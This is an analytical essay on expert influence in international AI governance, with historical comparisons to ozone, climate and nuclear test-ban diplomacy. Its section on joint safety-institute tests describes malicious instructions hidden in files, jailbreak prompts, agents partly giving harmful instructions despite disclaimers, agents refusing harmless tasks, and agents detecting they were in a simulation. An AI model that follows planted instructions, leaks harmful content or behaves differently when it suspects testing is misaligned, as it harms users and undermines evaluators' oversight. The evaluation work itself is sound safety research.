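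National advisers have the best chance of changing a text. On 10 February, EU governments' delegations received a revised draft of the New Delhi declaration in a restricted working paper, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). A scientist advising one of those governments could still have suggested a sentence, while an outside expert wasn't supposed to see the draft. But if a government ignores its adviser, the adviser usually can't say so in public.

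### From Seoul to New Delhi

Experts gained the most from the Seoul summit in May 2024. Scientists brought the interim International AI Safety Report, and governments issued a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science, which led to the network of safety institutes. Companies agreed that by the next summit, in Paris, they would publish safety frameworks setting out the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. Three had done so by November, according to *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024). None of these agreements was binding, and the interim report came out too close to the summit to have influenced much of what governments agreed there.

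AI safety was getting less attention by the Paris summit in February 2025, although the first full Safety Report had just come out. An opinion piece in The Straits Times described how talk of risk moved to back rooms and side discussions, chiefly because of American pressure, while President Macron promoted French companies. Stuart Russell complained that the summit had turned to "commercial opportunities". Neither the United States nor Britain signed the declaration, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*. American pressure can't have been the only cause. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* also points to sharper competition between countries and the arrival of strong open models such as DeepSeek-R1, and notes that the EU was retreating from its own strictest proposals.

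The scientists published their second full report on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit. In a press release for the International AI Safety Report (2026), Bengio's office said the findings would inform the discussions there. They may have informed the discussions, but the AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration doesn't mention the report. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses the word "safety". Its seven themes include skills, energy efficiency and wider access to AI. A short passage on "secure and trusted AI" recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. Safety researchers could contribute more easily to the Commons than to anything else in the declaration.

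India got a very broad coalition in exchange. Oneindia's *New Delhi Declaration On AI Adopted* (2026) reported that 88 countries and organisations had endorsed the declaration, and that more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment had been promised. Vikaspedia, an Indian government information site, later put the number of endorsers at 91. They include the United States, Britain and China. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) called the meeting a decisive shift from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits.

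Only a week separated the scientists' report from the revised draft, so earlier publication might have helped them a little. But nominees of 29 governments had given feedback on the report, so many governments already knew roughly what it would contain. India, the host, wanted a text about access and growth, and the United States had refused to sign a declaration the year before. A paragraph on loss of control could have led the United States to refuse again. Experts who want such a paragraph in a future declaration will need a host that wants it too. The next summit is in Switzerland in 2027.

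### The missing American endorsement

The United States declined to back the 2026 Safety Report. Bengio confirmed this when the report came out, and said that American officials had commented on earlier versions but would not sign the final one. The Commerce Department, which the 2025 edition had named, did not respond to a request for comment, so there is no stated reason for the refusal.

The administration may have disliked the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international bodies, as it did from the World Health Organization that January. Its vote against the UN panel's members nine days later fits the second explanation. But its main objection then was that the UN was exceeding its mandate, which can't apply to the Safety Report because the report is not a UN project.

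Governments' nominees gave "technical feedback only", as Bengio and colleagues put it, so the American government's decision to decline took nothing out of the report's text. The decision matters more to diplomats, who can no longer present the report to Washington as one the American government has already accepted.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, after six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings briefing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first.

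The ranking comes from those who chose to write in, so it can't show what the public wants. It also doesn't show that governments are indifferent to safety, which they may have ranked a close second. Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, so it makes sense for them to ask for training and computers before rules. They might also question what the UN already offers. A UNESCO official told the Dialogue that UN bodies run 623 AI capacity-building initiatives, only 87 of which involve more than one body, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

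Experts can work with this preference by proposing programmes that train a country's officials to test AI models. This training is both capacity-building and safety work, and is easier for a finance ministry to approve than a treaty.

The large powers came with different aims:

- The United States sent a White House science adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Two weeks earlier, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg had urged governments to see AI "through the lens of opportunity", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).
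- The EU wanted an independent scientific baseline. In its statement, which the EU's diplomatic service published as EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), it warned of a "race to the bottom" and complained that the political debate on AI was outpacing the empirical one. It also called it critical that the panel work free of outside pressure.
- China has backed the UN process. Global Times' *Why the US shows little interest in global AI governance* (2026), a commentary in a state-run newspaper, urged Washington to join in and suggested cooperating on incident notices and methods of testing frontier models. A newspaper commentary is weaker evidence of Beijing's position than a delegate's speech would be.

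Both rivals were also building their own forums. At a June meeting in Washington, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of AI growth. In July, 29 countries, none of them Western and few of them African, signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. An independent expert who accepts an invitation from either forum may find it harder to be heard in the other.

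The Dialogue made no decisions about frontier AI. Two weeks later, Brookings gathered people from several countries to discuss it under the Chatham House rule. Some called the Dialogue the first real chance for poorer countries to influence global AI governance, and thought the panel's report had moved the UN's attention beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the discussion abstract. Because the rule keeps speakers anonymous, outsiders can't tell whether the hopeful participants had organised the event.

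The timetable is a more concrete problem. The panel's members serve until February 2029, but the General Assembly has mandated only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Unless governments renew the Dialogue, the panel will not be able to present its 2028 report there. Governments could decide whether to renew it when they review the Global Digital Compact, which they plan to do at the same time as the New York session. Supporters of the Dialogue therefore have until then to show that it is useful, and the new UN secretary-general may have other priorities.

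### The network of safety institutes

Safety institutes give experts a less public way to advise governments, one that depends less on declarations. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aim to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest solutions. The network started work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

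A year later the members dropped "safety" from the name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December 2025, presented the change as a sign of evolving priorities. Britain became coordinator, and all ten members stayed.

Adan, Guest and Araujo considered it low-risk for the network's members to exchange testing software, definitions of an incident and lessons about running an institute. Test results are harder to share, because a company may refuse to let one institute test its model if nine others will see the results, and some results concern national security. The network has mostly worked on shared methods.

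### Three joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. The next exercise, in February 2025, had one strand on cybersecurity and another on whether safeguards hold in different languages. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), institutes helped to translate over 6,000 prompts for the language strand, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). In Kiswahili, for example, models sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions.

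The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Britain led a strand on cybersecurity and Singapore one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, explain how the Singaporean strand worked:

1. The institutes collected 156 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks, and translated them from English into eight other languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as retrieving another person's chat history. Others were harmless but had a malicious instruction hidden in a file, or were ambiguous, such as sending information to someone who shares a name with another contact.
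2. Singapore gave the tasks to two AI models, with simulated tools so that nothing could cause real damage.
3. People who knew each language marked every attempt as a pass or a fail. For a malicious task, only a refusal passed. For a harmless one, the agent had to do the work without causing harm, or ask for clarification where it needed to.
4. Two other AI models marked the same attempts, so that the institutes could see how often automated judges agree with people.

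The larger agent, a closed commercial model, passed 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller open one passed 23%. In the earlier exercise, which used ordinary conversation, the best scores reached about 99%. Seah and colleagues thought the gap might mean that agents are harder to make safe, but cautioned that the models and topics also differed.

The pass rate also mixes safety with competence. An agent that refused a harmless task, or couldn't work the tools, could fail without doing anything dangerous, and in English about 30% of harmless tasks ended this way. The sample is also small: by a standard calculation, a score of 46% on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and each model attempted each task only once per language. The results therefore can't support a ranking of languages, and a minister should not read 46% as the share of the time an agent behaves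 safely.

The findings about method are more useful. One automated judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of attempts, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient, and they did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A regulator in Nairobi who relied on an automated judge would therefore miss more unsafe behaviour than its English scores would suggest. Some agents also detected that they were in a simulation.

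Some members had more control over the exercises than others. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, reviewed the published records of all three exercises and found that the institutes in the lead always ran the models too. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but according to the records, Singapore ran them. Canada, a much richer country, has no documented model runs either, so money alone doesn't explain this division of work. Both countries may have preferred it. Still, a government that has only translated and marked answers may be unable to repeat a test when a new model appears. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one strand. That would slow an exercise down, but more countries could then check a company's claims themselves.

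### Whether measurement can outlast politics

One reason to expect shared measurement to last is that governments with opposite policies need it. A government that wants companies to adopt AI quickly needs to know whether a system works, and one that fears AI needs to know what the system can do. Technical staff can also agree on how to report uncertainty without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable, and their agreement doesn't need a president's signature.

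The American record gives this argument some support. The United States refused the Paris declaration, voted against the UN panel's members and declined to back the Safety Report, but it stayed in the network. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed points on which members agreed, such as that evaluators should state their purpose before they test and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. Later that year, members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators. It builds on a document by the American standards agency, NIST, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Members plan to work on agents next.

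But the United States took no part in the third joint test, and Adan and Wiaterek's group found no published exercise after it. Guidance on good practice is valuable, though members can agree on it more easily than on a test result that embarrasses one country's leading company. The members have also not decided whether evaluations should use "risk models", which describe how a capability could lead to real harm. If they leave these out, their work may survive changes of government partly because it contains so little about danger.

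An institute can also lose its domestic role while remaining in the international network. In May 2026 the American member, which is part of NIST, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The following month, an executive order created a voluntary scheme under which companies give the government up to 30 days' access to new models. The order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gave NIST only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the scheme would connect with the institute's testing. If it doesn't, the American experts who know the network's methods best may not be advising on releases.

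China is still not a member. In 2024, Adan and colleagues suggested admitting Chinese universities or individual researchers as associates or observers, since existing members might not accept the Chinese government. In July 2026, a Chinese state research academy instead launched an international initiative in Geneva to pool testing resources. The two efforts could eventually compare methods. If their methods diverge, the US and Chinese governments could each cite a respectable test showing that their own country's models are safe.

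### Company leaders at the table

Experts increasingly share these forums with the heads of the companies they study, and are sometimes replaced by them. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, national leaders discussed regulation, networks and infrastructure with AI executives over a working lunch. France had invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Mistral, and Tanner and colleagues mention no independent scientist among the guests. The leaders then adopted commitments on child safety. Their texts left out the Hiroshima process, a G7 scheme through which companies report how they manage AI risks. The scheme had been updated only weeks before, though the lunch can't be shown to have caused the omission.

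The AI for Good Global Commission makes such contact permanent. The ITU launched it on 2 July, a day after the UN panel released its report. Its members are about 44 heads of state and government, leaders of UN agencies, and executives from companies including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. The executives are not bound by the UN panel's ban on recommendations. The commission's first priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, and helping them is a worthy aim that also suits companies selling cloud computing and chips.

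In September 2026, company leaders briefed the UN Security Council. The Council's rules let it invite anyone it considers competent to supply information, so its members control access, and a briefing does not oblige them to act. That same week, Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his position even with Xi's. The United States could veto Council action based on such a briefing.

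There are good reasons to invite AI company leaders, who know what their unreleased models can do and can change a company's conduct without waiting for a law. They also don't always ask for less oversight than governments do. On 21 September, twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global oversight body for AI. The United States did not join them. *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) noted that the idea echoed a proposal by Anthropic.

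A diplomat has no easy way to tell whether Anthropic proposed the body because the world needs one, because it would suit Anthropic better than the alternatives, or both. Anything company leaders say about a rival's model may also serve their own interests. Meetings with them take up time too, and a head of government who has spent two hours on AI with six chief executives may feel well briefed and skip the scientists. Adan, Guest and Araujo worried about industry capture even in the safety network and suggested limiting companies to observer status in particular working groups.

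Organisers can put an independent scientist in the same session as the companies, with equal time and a right to ask questions, and have a safety institute check what the companies claim. They can also ask each company for a written promise with a deadline. The companies at Seoul made one about their safety frameworks, so outsiders could check six months later and found that only three had been published.

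## What ozone, climate and nuclear testing show about scientists' influence

Scientists were advising governments on global dangers decades before the first AI summit. Their work on ozone, climate change and nuclear testing preceded well-known treaties, though historians still dispute how much credit they deserve. To judge their influence in each case, it helps to look at what the scientists did, what governments did next, and what else could explain the governments' actions.

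### Ozone: a treaty before the cause was clear

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, rise into the stratosphere, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss, but it would cause skin cancer and damage crops because the ozone layer blocks ultraviolet radiation.

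Some governments and companies acted anyway. According to NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion*, Johnson Wax, a big American maker of spray cans, soon gave up CFCs, and Oregon banned them in aerosols. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. DuPont, the largest producer, denied that there was a problem. The European Community had the same studies but adopted weaker limits. Other uses of CFCs kept growing. By 1984, US and world production had passed pre-ban levels, according to Monotonous Menagerie (2011), a blog with notes on an academic history of the treaty.

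In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which did not require cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Two months later, the British Antarctic Survey published its discovery that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply each spring. In September 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC production by the end of the century, although scientists had not yet established that CFCs were causing the Antarctic hole. A scientific panel largely settled that question in March 1988, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making the gases.

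Governments kept tightening the treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end most CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries up to 1996. A timeline by Duke University's Bass Connections shows that they later restricted the chemicals that replaced CFCs. In 2007 they sped up the phase-out of one group because it still harmed ozone and also warmed the climate. In 2016 they agreed to phase down another group that did not harm the ozone layer but warmed the climate.

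### What Haas and Litfin disagree about

Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, gave much of the credit for the rules to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers. They gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both write their policies. Haas concluded that this community had affected the timing and strictness of the rules. DuPont's reversal in 1988 fits his account well because it came so soon after the panel's findings.

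One weakness is how he drew the community's boundaries. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists Molina, Rowland and NASA's Robert Watson among the community's members, but also two State Department officials. One of them, Richard Benedick, was the chief American negotiator in Montreal. If the negotiator belongs to the community, the claim that the community influenced American policy is partly true by definition.

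Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* (1994) put more weight on "knowledge brokers", intermediaries who take scientists' findings to policymakers and decide how to present them. In her view, knowledge and power shape each other. According to India Environment Portal's review of the book, *Science backs the politically correct*, framing and interpretation are central to this approach, and the ozone case shows that the epistemic community account is incomplete.

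The early history supports Litfin. Americans and Europeans read the same science and adopted different policies, which suggests that their interests affected how they interpreted it. The scientific consensus had also become less alarming by 1984, when the US National Academy of Sciences estimated an eventual ozone loss of between 2% and 4%, down from about 16% in 1979. Then the Antarctic ozone hole, which the models had not predicted, created a sense of crisis before anyone could explain it. Haas's account better fits the years after 1987, when the treaty had a standing scientific panel and governments tightened the rules as the panel's evidence came in.

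The consensus and the framing would have helped less if CFCs had been irreplaceable. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argued that ozone depletion was easier to solve with technology than most environmental problems, which made companies central. He accepted that regulation had pushed firms to innovate, but thought the usual account overlooked their technological power. DuPont had already backed international limits in 1986 and could expect to sell the replacements. Governments therefore faced a moderate cost and a divided industry, so the ozone treaty is a fairly easy test of scientists' influence.

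### Climate: stronger evidence, looser promises

Each of the three main climate agreements followed an assessment by the IPCC.

| IPCC assessment | What it said about the cause | Next agreement | What governments promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Human emissions will warm the planet, but clear detection may take a decade or more | Framework Convention, 1992 | Rich countries would aim to return emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, without a binding duty |
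| 1995 | There is a "discernible human influence" on climate | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Rich countries would cut emissions by about 5% from 1990 levels by 2008–2012 |
| 2013–14 | Humans are "extremely likely" to be the main cause of warming since 1950 | Paris Agreement, 2015 | Every country would set its own target, and together they would keep warming well below 2°C |

Scientists grew more certain at each step, but governments' obligations did not grow to match. The Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions targets for rich countries, while the Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own. Emissions have fallen in many rich countries but risen worldwide, and the IPCC put global greenhouse gas emissions in 2019 at 54% above their 1990 level. They might have risen further without the agreements, though nobody can observe what would have happened.

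Velasco and colleagues describe the IPCC's assessments as the scientific foundation of the Paris Agreement. That description is fair, but the assessments didn't determine what governments agreed to. Governments also sometimes influenced what the IPCC studied. Small island states pushed for the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and governments wrote it into the Paris text before asking the IPCC for a special report on it, which appeared in 2018.

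Domestic politics explains the strength of the agreements better than the reports do. In July 1997, months before Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. In November 2014, before the Paris Agreement, the American and Chinese presidents announced their targets together. The agreement let countries choose their own targets, so it didn't need the Senate's approval.

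Scholars still disagree about why such strong evidence had so little effect. *Cosmopolitan Knowledge*, an essay written after the disappointing Copenhagen summit of 2009, points out that people had long expected scientific agreement to make action easier by giving everyone the same facts. By that reasoning, climate change should have been an easy case. *The role of expertise in governance processes*, which compares climate with ozone, treats national interests and sovereignty as just as important as claims to knowledge. A simpler difference, which more convincing reports could not change, is that a few chemical firms made CFCs, whereas nearly everyone burns fossil fuels, and for most of this period the alternatives were expensive.

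### Nuclear testing: the experts of 1958

In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo was far more powerful than expected. Its radioactive fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them. Scientists challenged official assurances that fallout was harmless. In 1955, the UN set up a scientific committee on radiation, an early model for later panels.

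In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. They came as individuals and hoped to influence governments, keep scientists in contact and educate the public, according to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018). The steel magnate Cyrus Eaton paid for the first meetings. The organisers later broke with him to protect their reputation for neutrality, because many Americans saw his campaigning as pro-Soviet.

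Governments soon convened experts of their own. President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on how to monitor a test ban before political talks began. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suspected a delaying tactic but agreed. Western and Eastern experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 and agreed fairly easily on how to detect explosions in the air and the sea. Underground explosions were much harder, because the signal could look like an earthquake and the experts had data from only one American test, Rainier.

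Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, describe three designs for a monitoring network:

- The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts.
- Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events as large as a one-kiloton explosion would take about 650 stations.
- The British proposed 160 to 170 land posts, which they thought could identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons.

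Both sides accepted a system based on the British design. The experts called it technically feasible, and formal negotiations opened on 31 October. But they had not resolved the political question of who would decide when inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor.

### How the experts fell out

New American underground tests that October suggested that the agreed network could reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons, not five. A physicist at RAND, a research organisation with close ties to the US military, calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge cavern could reduce its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. This theory of "decoupling" implied that a country determined to cheat could hide a large explosion.

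Experts met again in Geneva in late 1959 to examine the new data. In his history of that meeting, Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, shows how much depended on apparently small technical choices. Both sides wanted a formula linking an explosion's yield in kilotons, Y, to its seismic magnitude, M:

- American scientists: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet scientists: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

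The Soviet scientists had excluded readings they considered unreliable. The two formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons but diverge for smaller bombs. A one-kiloton test would have a magnitude of 3.65 by the American formula and 4.2 by the Soviet one. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so the Americans expected monitors to face 25,000 comparable earthquakes a year, while the Soviets eventually estimated 3,000.

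Every scientist took his own country's side on these questions. They weren't simply obeying their governments, because the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. Hans Bethe wanted one, yet he defended the decoupling theory that threatened it. Barth found no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that Washington had told its scientists to stress disagreement. The data were uncertain enough that each side could honestly reach the conclusion its government preferred.

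American pessimism about detecting underground tests shows that experts can be influential and badly wrong. In 1959 the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales report that the real number is about zero. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard that the United States wanted in 1963, even though governments never built the Geneva network. But the belief that underground tests could not be monitored adequately had helped keep them out of the treaty, and countries carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades.

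The dispute led the US Defense Department to increase funding for seismology more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. The money paid for much of the science that later made underground tests detectable.

### What Pugwash contributed to the 1963 treaty

British Pugwash (2025) claims that a Pugwash meeting in 1962 influenced the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Three American and three Soviet scientists suggested there that a ban could be monitored with sealed automatic seismographs, or "black boxes". According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviet Union took up the idea in the official talks that November. The Americans welcomed a discussion of the boxes but still wanted inspections. By January 1963 the Americans thought they might accept as few as seven boxes on Soviet soil, while the Soviets offered three. The idea stalled, and the treaty that the United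 States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union concluded in July has no provision for verification.

The black-box proposal is good evidence that an unofficial meeting could get an idea into official negotiations within months. It does little to show that Pugwash produced the treaty, because governments reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, which the boxes were meant to detect.

Barth credits the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 with making both sides serious about a test ban. Fallout had risen sharply after two years of heavy testing, and a change in American strategy had reduced the need for very large warheads. People outside science also helped. According to Peace and Health Blog's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* (2023), Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and anti-nuclear campaigner, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev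 and helped write the speech that improved relations before the final talks. The blog is sympathetic to such campaigns, so it may overstate his importance.

Historians also disagree about whether the treaty was a success. It reduced fallout but left both superpowers free to develop weapons through underground tests. Waldegrave writes in *The Partial Test-Ban Treaty* that for the British government of the time it represented the failure of larger hopes.

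Kraft and colleagues consider Pugwash's influence hard to assess because many records remain classified and the conversations were informal. They think Pugwash arguably changed prevailing opinion and may also have affected policy directly. Critics have argued that scientists campaigning for arms control unknowingly served Soviet foreign policy.

### The monitoring project of 1986

Detecting underground tests became an issue again in August 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. President Reagan declined. One of Gorbachev's advisers was the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who already knew the American physicist Frank von Hippel through exchanges between scientists. Von Hippel (2013) admitted that in 1983 and 1984 the Americans hadn't known Velikhov belonged to Gorbachev's circle.

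In October 1985 Velikhov told von Hippel that foreigners could put seismometers around the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025) calls this an astonishing reversal of Soviet secrecy. When von Hippel visited him the following April, Velikhov's first words were "Got any ideas?" (Princeton Program on Science and Global Security, *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control*, 2021).

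von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, describe what followed. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed joint stations around both countries' test sites. Velikhov obtained government approval over a weekend and signed an agreement. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July and began setting up three stations. Their instruments recorded higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally used, which made it easier to tell an explosion from an earthquake.

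The project may have helped Gorbachev continue his halt to nuclear testing, but it cannot explain why he stopped, because he had done so almost a year earlier. *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*, a newspaper report from July 1986, says that an international panel of scientists met him and urged him to extend the halt beyond its 6 August deadline. He extended it to the end of the year, though he may have intended to anyway.

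The effects were slower in Washington. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted for a reciprocal halt to tests above one kiloton, but supporters needed six years to win enough votes in the Senate. By the time a moratorium became law in October 1992, the Soviet Union no longer existed. Negotiators completed a comprehensive test ban in 1996. The treaty has not entered into force, although every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has apparently observed it since 1998.

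The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has made the strongest case that scientists influenced the Soviet government. His book *Unarmed Forces* (1999) draws on Russian archives and interviews with activists and officials. His earlier article, *The paradox of state strength* (1995), argues that a transnational community of disarmament supporters had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy in the 1980s, including on nuclear testing. In the centralised Soviet state, the leadership was hard to reach, but anyone who reached it could have a large effect. After 1989 scientists could promote their ideas more freely but had less success in getting them carried out.

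According to the Arms Control Association's *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*, the KGB recorded a conversation in Moscow between two American scientists and the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov about Reagan's planned missile defences, and had it translated for Gorbachev. This gave an American scientist's argument an unplanned route to the Soviet leader, but the transcript doesn't show that Gorbachev read it or changed his mind.

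Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) give more weight to the Soviet Union's economic difficulties. They complain that scholars have produced dozens of complex models of how ideas changed Soviet policy, but only a few bare accounts of the material pressures on it. The two explanations are partly compatible, because a weak economy could have made Gorbachev want to end the arms race, while the scientists gave him a practical way to show that he meant it. Economic pressure alone doesn't explain why he let American seismologists into Kazakhstan.

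### The failures that nobody studies

These three histories are a biased sample because they are all famous. Researchers, funders and former participants have more reason to write about a treaty than about a committee whose report had no effect. People who study mainly successes will find plenty of expert panels with access to leaders, and may conclude that access works without counting the panels that had access and changed nothing.

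Participants also write much of the history. Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015) state in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* that the issue's contributors were closely involved in protecting the ozone layer or the climate. Most of the detailed account of the 1986 project comes from von Hippel and Cochran, who helped run it. Participants know things that outsiders don't, but they seldom know what else leaders were considering.

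The historical record also includes failures. Between 1946 and 1957, eminent physicists including Robert Oppenheimer helped the American government design a system to control nuclear arms, but the negotiations produced no agreement. To account for such failures, Evangelista compared issues on which transnational groups were active with issues on which they were absent, and included cases in which Soviet policy did not soften. A similar study of AI would have to include abandoned dialogues and unread reports, which are much harder to find than declarations.

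### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Five conditions recur in these histories. They are only hypotheses, because five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways and three cases cover at most three of those combinations. The nuclear column refers to the 1963 treaty.

| Condition | Ozone | Climate | Nuclear testing | Frontier AI | What people dispute about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable harm | Yes, after 1985 | Yes | Yes, for fallout | Partly: people can count incidents but cannot measure the chance of a catastrophe | Whether incidents such as the Hugging Face breach are early signs of loss of control |
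| Few producers | Yes, a few chemical firms | No | Yes, three governments negotiated | Mostly: a few firms, largely in the US and China | Whether models that anyone can download will spread the same capabilities |
| Available substitutes | Yes, within a few years | Few at first, many more now | Yes, underground tests | Mostly no | Whether narrower AI systems could deliver most of the benefits |
| Means of checking | Yes, from production and trade | Mostly, from fuel use | Yes, except underground | Partly: inspectors can count chips but cannot confirm how a model will behave | Whether a country could hide chips or split up a training run |
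| Access to leaders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: scientists brief the UN and summits, but the US has rejected much of this work | Whether leaders listen to independent scientists or mainly to company heads |

Climate scientists could measure the harm and had access to leaders, and emissions could be checked reasonably well, but emissions still rose. They came from many producers, and for a long time there were no affordable substitutes for fossil fuels. Frontier AI has few producers, which is an advantage over climate. But no AI company can sell a safe replacement for its most capable model, as DuPont could for CFCs, so an AI developer has more to lose from a limit than DuPont did.

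The 1963 test ban treaty suggests how governments might get around the lack of a substitute. They banned the tests that did visible harm and continued testing underground. A comparable AI agreement would restrict the release of dangerous models while letting companies continue to develop them internally. Rivals would accept this more readily than a general slowdown. It could prevent some misuse, but would do little to prevent accidents during development, such as the Hugging Face breach.

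## Testing whether experts changed government decisions on AI

Nearly everyone involved in expert advice has a reason to exaggerate its effect. Advisers want their work to have mattered, funders want results, and a minister may like to credit scientists with a decision she made for other reasons. Historians needed decades and open archives to judge how much experts influenced the ozone and nuclear cases, and they still disagree. Most official papers on AI are still closed, so a careful procedure matters more here than in those cases.

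### A procedure for judging a claim

1. Name the decision. "The report influenced AI policy" is too vague to test. The claim needs a specific act, a date and a person or body that decided. It should also specify whether the experts affected whether the government acted, when it acted, or what it chose.
2. List the rival explanations, such as an accident, an election, company lobbying, pressure from another state, or a plan that officials already had.
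3. Work out what each explanation predicts. If a scientist's memo led to a rule, the rule should first appear in drafts written after the memo arrived. If an accident led to it, the rule should appear after the accident, whether or not anyone had read the memo.
4. Look for the traces: dated drafts, meeting logs, emails, and testimony, preferably from people with nothing to gain from the answer.
5. State what would have happened without the experts. This is always a judgement, but it shows how strong the claim is. "Without the letter, there would have been no summit" is much harder to defend than "without the letter, the summit would have spent less time on loss of control".

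People often skip the third step and collect whatever fits their story. Evidence that every explanation predicts can't help anyone choose between them.

### The tests of process tracing

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four tests of evidence, which differ in how much passing strengthens a claim and how much failing weakens it. Suppose a scientist says that her briefing led a ministry to make AI companies report serious incidents within 72 hours.

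| Test | Example | If the evidence is there | If it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Ministry officials went to her lecture | The claim is slightly more likely | The claim is slightly less likely |
| Hoop | The ministry had her briefing before it chose the deadline | The claim survives | The claim fails |
| Smoking gun | An official's email tells the drafters to use her deadline | The claim has strong support | Little changes, since officials seldom write such emails |
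| Doubly decisive | The ministry's complete file traces the deadline to her briefing and to nothing else | The claim holds and its rivals fail | The claim fails |

The matching number is only weak evidence that she influenced the ministry. EU data protection law already gives companies 72 hours to report a data breach to regulators, and the ministry could have copied that. If she had proposed 60 hours and the ministry had chosen 60, the match would be much stronger evidence.

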